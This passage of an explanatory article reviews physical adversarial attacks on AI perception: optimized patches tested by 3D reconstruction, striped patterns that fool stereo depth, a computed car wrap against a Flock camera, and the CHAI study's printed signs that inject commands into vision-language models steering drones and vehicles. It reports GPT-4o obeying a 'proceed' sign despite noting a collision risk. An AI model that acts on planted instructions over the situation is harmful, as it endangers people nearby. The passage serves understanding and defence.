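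Memory also can't explain the car results by itself, because C1 resisted every attack without such a memory, while C2 has one and missed the stop sign. Differences between the detectors must account for much of the outcome. The slow test speed may also have mattered, because it gave the cars unusually many chances to detect the sign. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 miles an hour.

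Requiring several detections before the car stores a sign makes fake signs less effective but real signs easier to hide. If the car in the example above needed detections in three of the five stretches, the appearing attack's success rate would fall from 97% to 50%, and the hiding attack's would rise from 3% to 50%.

### One patch seen from many positions

Tests on real cars are slow and cover few camera positions. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, developed a faster method that still uses real places. They photograph a scene from many positions and reconstruct it in three dimensions from small, soft-edged coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. They then attach a fixed adversarial patch to an object in the reconstruction and render the scene from new positions.

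To check the method, they printed patches, stuck them on seven real objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed each object about 300 times. They compared the attack success rate in these photographs with the rates in the reconstruction and in images made with a common shortcut, which warps a flat patch and pastes it into each picture. The classifier was the same vision transformer for which they had computed the patches.

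| Distance and viewing angle | Real photographs | Reconstruction | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m, 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
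| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Even with full knowledge of the model, the attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the real photographs. Tests with the pasted patch suggested a 60% success rate for close views from the side, but the real patch almost never worked there.

The reconstruction's overall rate was within a percentage point of the real one, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Beyond 3 metres, it overestimated the attack by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang therefore focus their main results on shorter distances. That limits what the method can show about road signs, which a car must recognize from much further away.

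They also tested patches in 59 scenes centred on single objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches that worked from the camera position used to compute them often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Optimizing over many views, in this case a realistic range of camera positions, widened that range. The driving scenes came from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo, but the patches attacked research models, so these results don't show how Waymo's own cars would respond.

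### Stripes that confuse depth measurement

A classifier isn't the only part of a vehicle that a pattern can fool. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing pictures from two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one does:

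distance = focal length in pixels × separation of the lenses / shift in pixels

For example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 30 centimetres apart, an object 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two pictures. To find the shift, a program looks for the same detail in both. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5 and 15 pixels match almost as well as the correct 10, but they give distances of 60 and 20 metres.

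This error can persist as the vehicle approaches, because halving the distance doubles both the correct shift and the spacing of the stripes in the picture. In the example, a match one stripe too far along makes the object seem a third closer than it is at any distance.

The Florida researchers, working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle ahead by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They tested defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled facility. The announcement names no commercial system that failed and gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the pattern would make a car on the road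 brake.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says this failure can also happen naturally, for example with a striped fence. That is plausible because the pattern only needs regular spacing, which ordinary objects often have.

### A car wrap and a licence-plate camera

Flock is an American company whose roadside cameras read licence plates and record features such as a car's make and colour. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity researcher, drove a Toyota Yaris covered in a computed pattern past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen said the camera recorded the Yaris but the software did not classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*.

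This test used a real product, but the evidence is thin. The Czech article *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* (Centrum.cz) notes that it was one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. Carscoops quotes no reply from Flock.

Swearingen's own claims are narrower than those in some of the coverage. When Wilmore interviewed him in June for *No Recognition* (2026), much of the work was still in simulation. By August he had run 31.7 million digital tests. He told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he could beat any single model he had tested, but was still looking for one pattern that works across many.

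Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports his claim that the patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms, and concludes that they can fool Flock cameras and police body cameras. That conclusion is unreliable because attacks that transfer between public models can fail on closed products, as Wang and colleagues' results on cars show.

A single miss is also hard to interpret without a control, because Flock cameras make mistakes even without a wrap. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that the city's cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, though reading a plate is a different task from detecting a car. A better test would send the same car past the camera many times with no wrap, with the computed wrap, and with an equally busy wrap that nobody had optimized.

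A Flock camera also takes many pictures of each car. In September, hackers took one down and copied its data, which Wired and 404 Media analysed. According to The Blaze's summary of their report, *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs at different exposures when something moves into view. It crops the parts that seem relevant, and Flock's servers identify the vehicle and plate.

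Suppose a wrap hid the car in 90% of photographs and one detection was enough to log it. If the photographs were independent, the wrap would hide the car in all 28 only about 5% of the time. The real chance would be higher, because photographs taken moments apart are similar. The wrap might also hide the car's make and model but leave the plate readable.

The Yaris was still visible in the footage, and its unusual pattern would make it easy for a person to spot. Carscoops describes a subtler approach by the journalist Benn Jordan, who showed a clear sticker that leaves a license plate readable to people but keeps software from reading it correctly.

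### Signs that give instructions

An attacker can also write the wrong answer on a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on vision-language models that choose actions for drones and vehicles. They used a language model to propose short commands, then a search program to find combinations of wording and colours that worked across several pictures. The method needs no access to the target model's weights.

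The tests used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open-weights model. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer with and without the sign. The pictures in the first three rows were not used in the search.

| Task | Source of the pictures | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a driving action | Recorded driving scenes | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |
| Identify a police car from a drone | Simulator | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
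| Choose a roof for a drone landing | Simulator | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| Stop behind an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Small robotic vehicle | 4% → 88% | 17% → 54% |
| Stop behind an obstacle, sign beside it | Small robotic vehicle | 4% → 93% | 17% → 42% |

The tests on the robotic vehicle provide physical evidence, since they used printed signs, changing light and a real camera. But the vehicle is a research platform, and none of these tests used a commercial car or drone. In a separate simulation of a complete flight, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted the drone to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof.

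The size of the pixel changes is almost useless for judging this attack. If a sign covers 5% of a picture and changes each value there by 100 grey levels, the RMS change over the whole picture is about 22 grey levels. Shuffling the letters would barely affect that figure but would remove the command. In the landing task, signs with optimized colours but poorly chosen words fooled GPT-4o only 6% of the time, compared with 73% when the search optimized both.

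The colours still mattered. Well-chosen words in plain colours worked 26% of the time in the same task. In one street scene, a sign that read "Proceed" failed until Burbano and colleagues changed its colours.

The error also has a different cause from one produced by an ordinary adversarial perturbation. GPT-4o transcribed the robot's sign correctly and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the robot to proceed. Burbano and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on GPT-4o to its better text recognition. Training a model to resist small pixel changes would therefore not address the main problem, and a model that reads better may be easier to misdirect.

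Ignoring all text is a poor defence, because a vehicle may need to follow a sign held by a road worker. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation. Bystanders can read an attacker's sign and report it, although signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which some bystanders may not understand.

### Other sensors and human supervision

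A second sensor helps most when the same distortion doesn't affect it. Stereo vision uses two cameras, but both record the same stripes. Radar and lidar measure distance from reflected radio waves or laser light, so a printed pattern should affect them much less. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on deceiving or jamming both. If a system brakes when any one sensor detects an obstacle, adding sensors also gives an attacker more ways to cause false braking.

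For traffic signs, the most useful second source may be a map. It could help a car notice that its camera has missed a stop sign, but not if the sign is too new or temporary to be on the map. Wang and colleagues confirmed camera-based sign recognition in 13 brands, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the camera is combined with another source. Maps could not have influenced their tests, because no map would list the signs they had put up temporarily on a car-park roof.

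Human supervision helps if the person can see the problem and has time to act. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a successful hiding attack removed a sign from the display, but an attentive driver could still see the sign through the windscreen. Drivers have less time to respond to automatic braking. Rampazzi warns that one unexpected hard brake could endanger the vehicles behind, and a driver may not be able to override it quickly enough.

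### Interference outside research

Most of the reported interference with Flock cameras is much cruder than a computed pattern. Some people vandalize the cameras (OPB, *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, 2026), and some drivers put reflective spray or film on their plates, hoping that glare will hide the characters (Motor1, *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic*). One New York driver spent $56 on two anti-camera stickers and still got a ticket after the police found the film on his plate.

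None of these accounts documents a criminal using an adversarial pattern to fool a camera. This fits the argument that real attackers usually have easier options than a small, carefully computed change. But computed patterns are starting to appear outside the laboratory. Swearingen's project raised more than $40,000 to produce patterned clothing, which buyers can wear in front of working cameras, whether or not it fools them.

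Successful uses may also leave little trace. Vandalism leaves a broken camera, and a reflective film leaves evidence on the plate. But Centrum.cz points out that a car the software fails to detect never enters the searchable database, so the operator may not notice that anything is missing.
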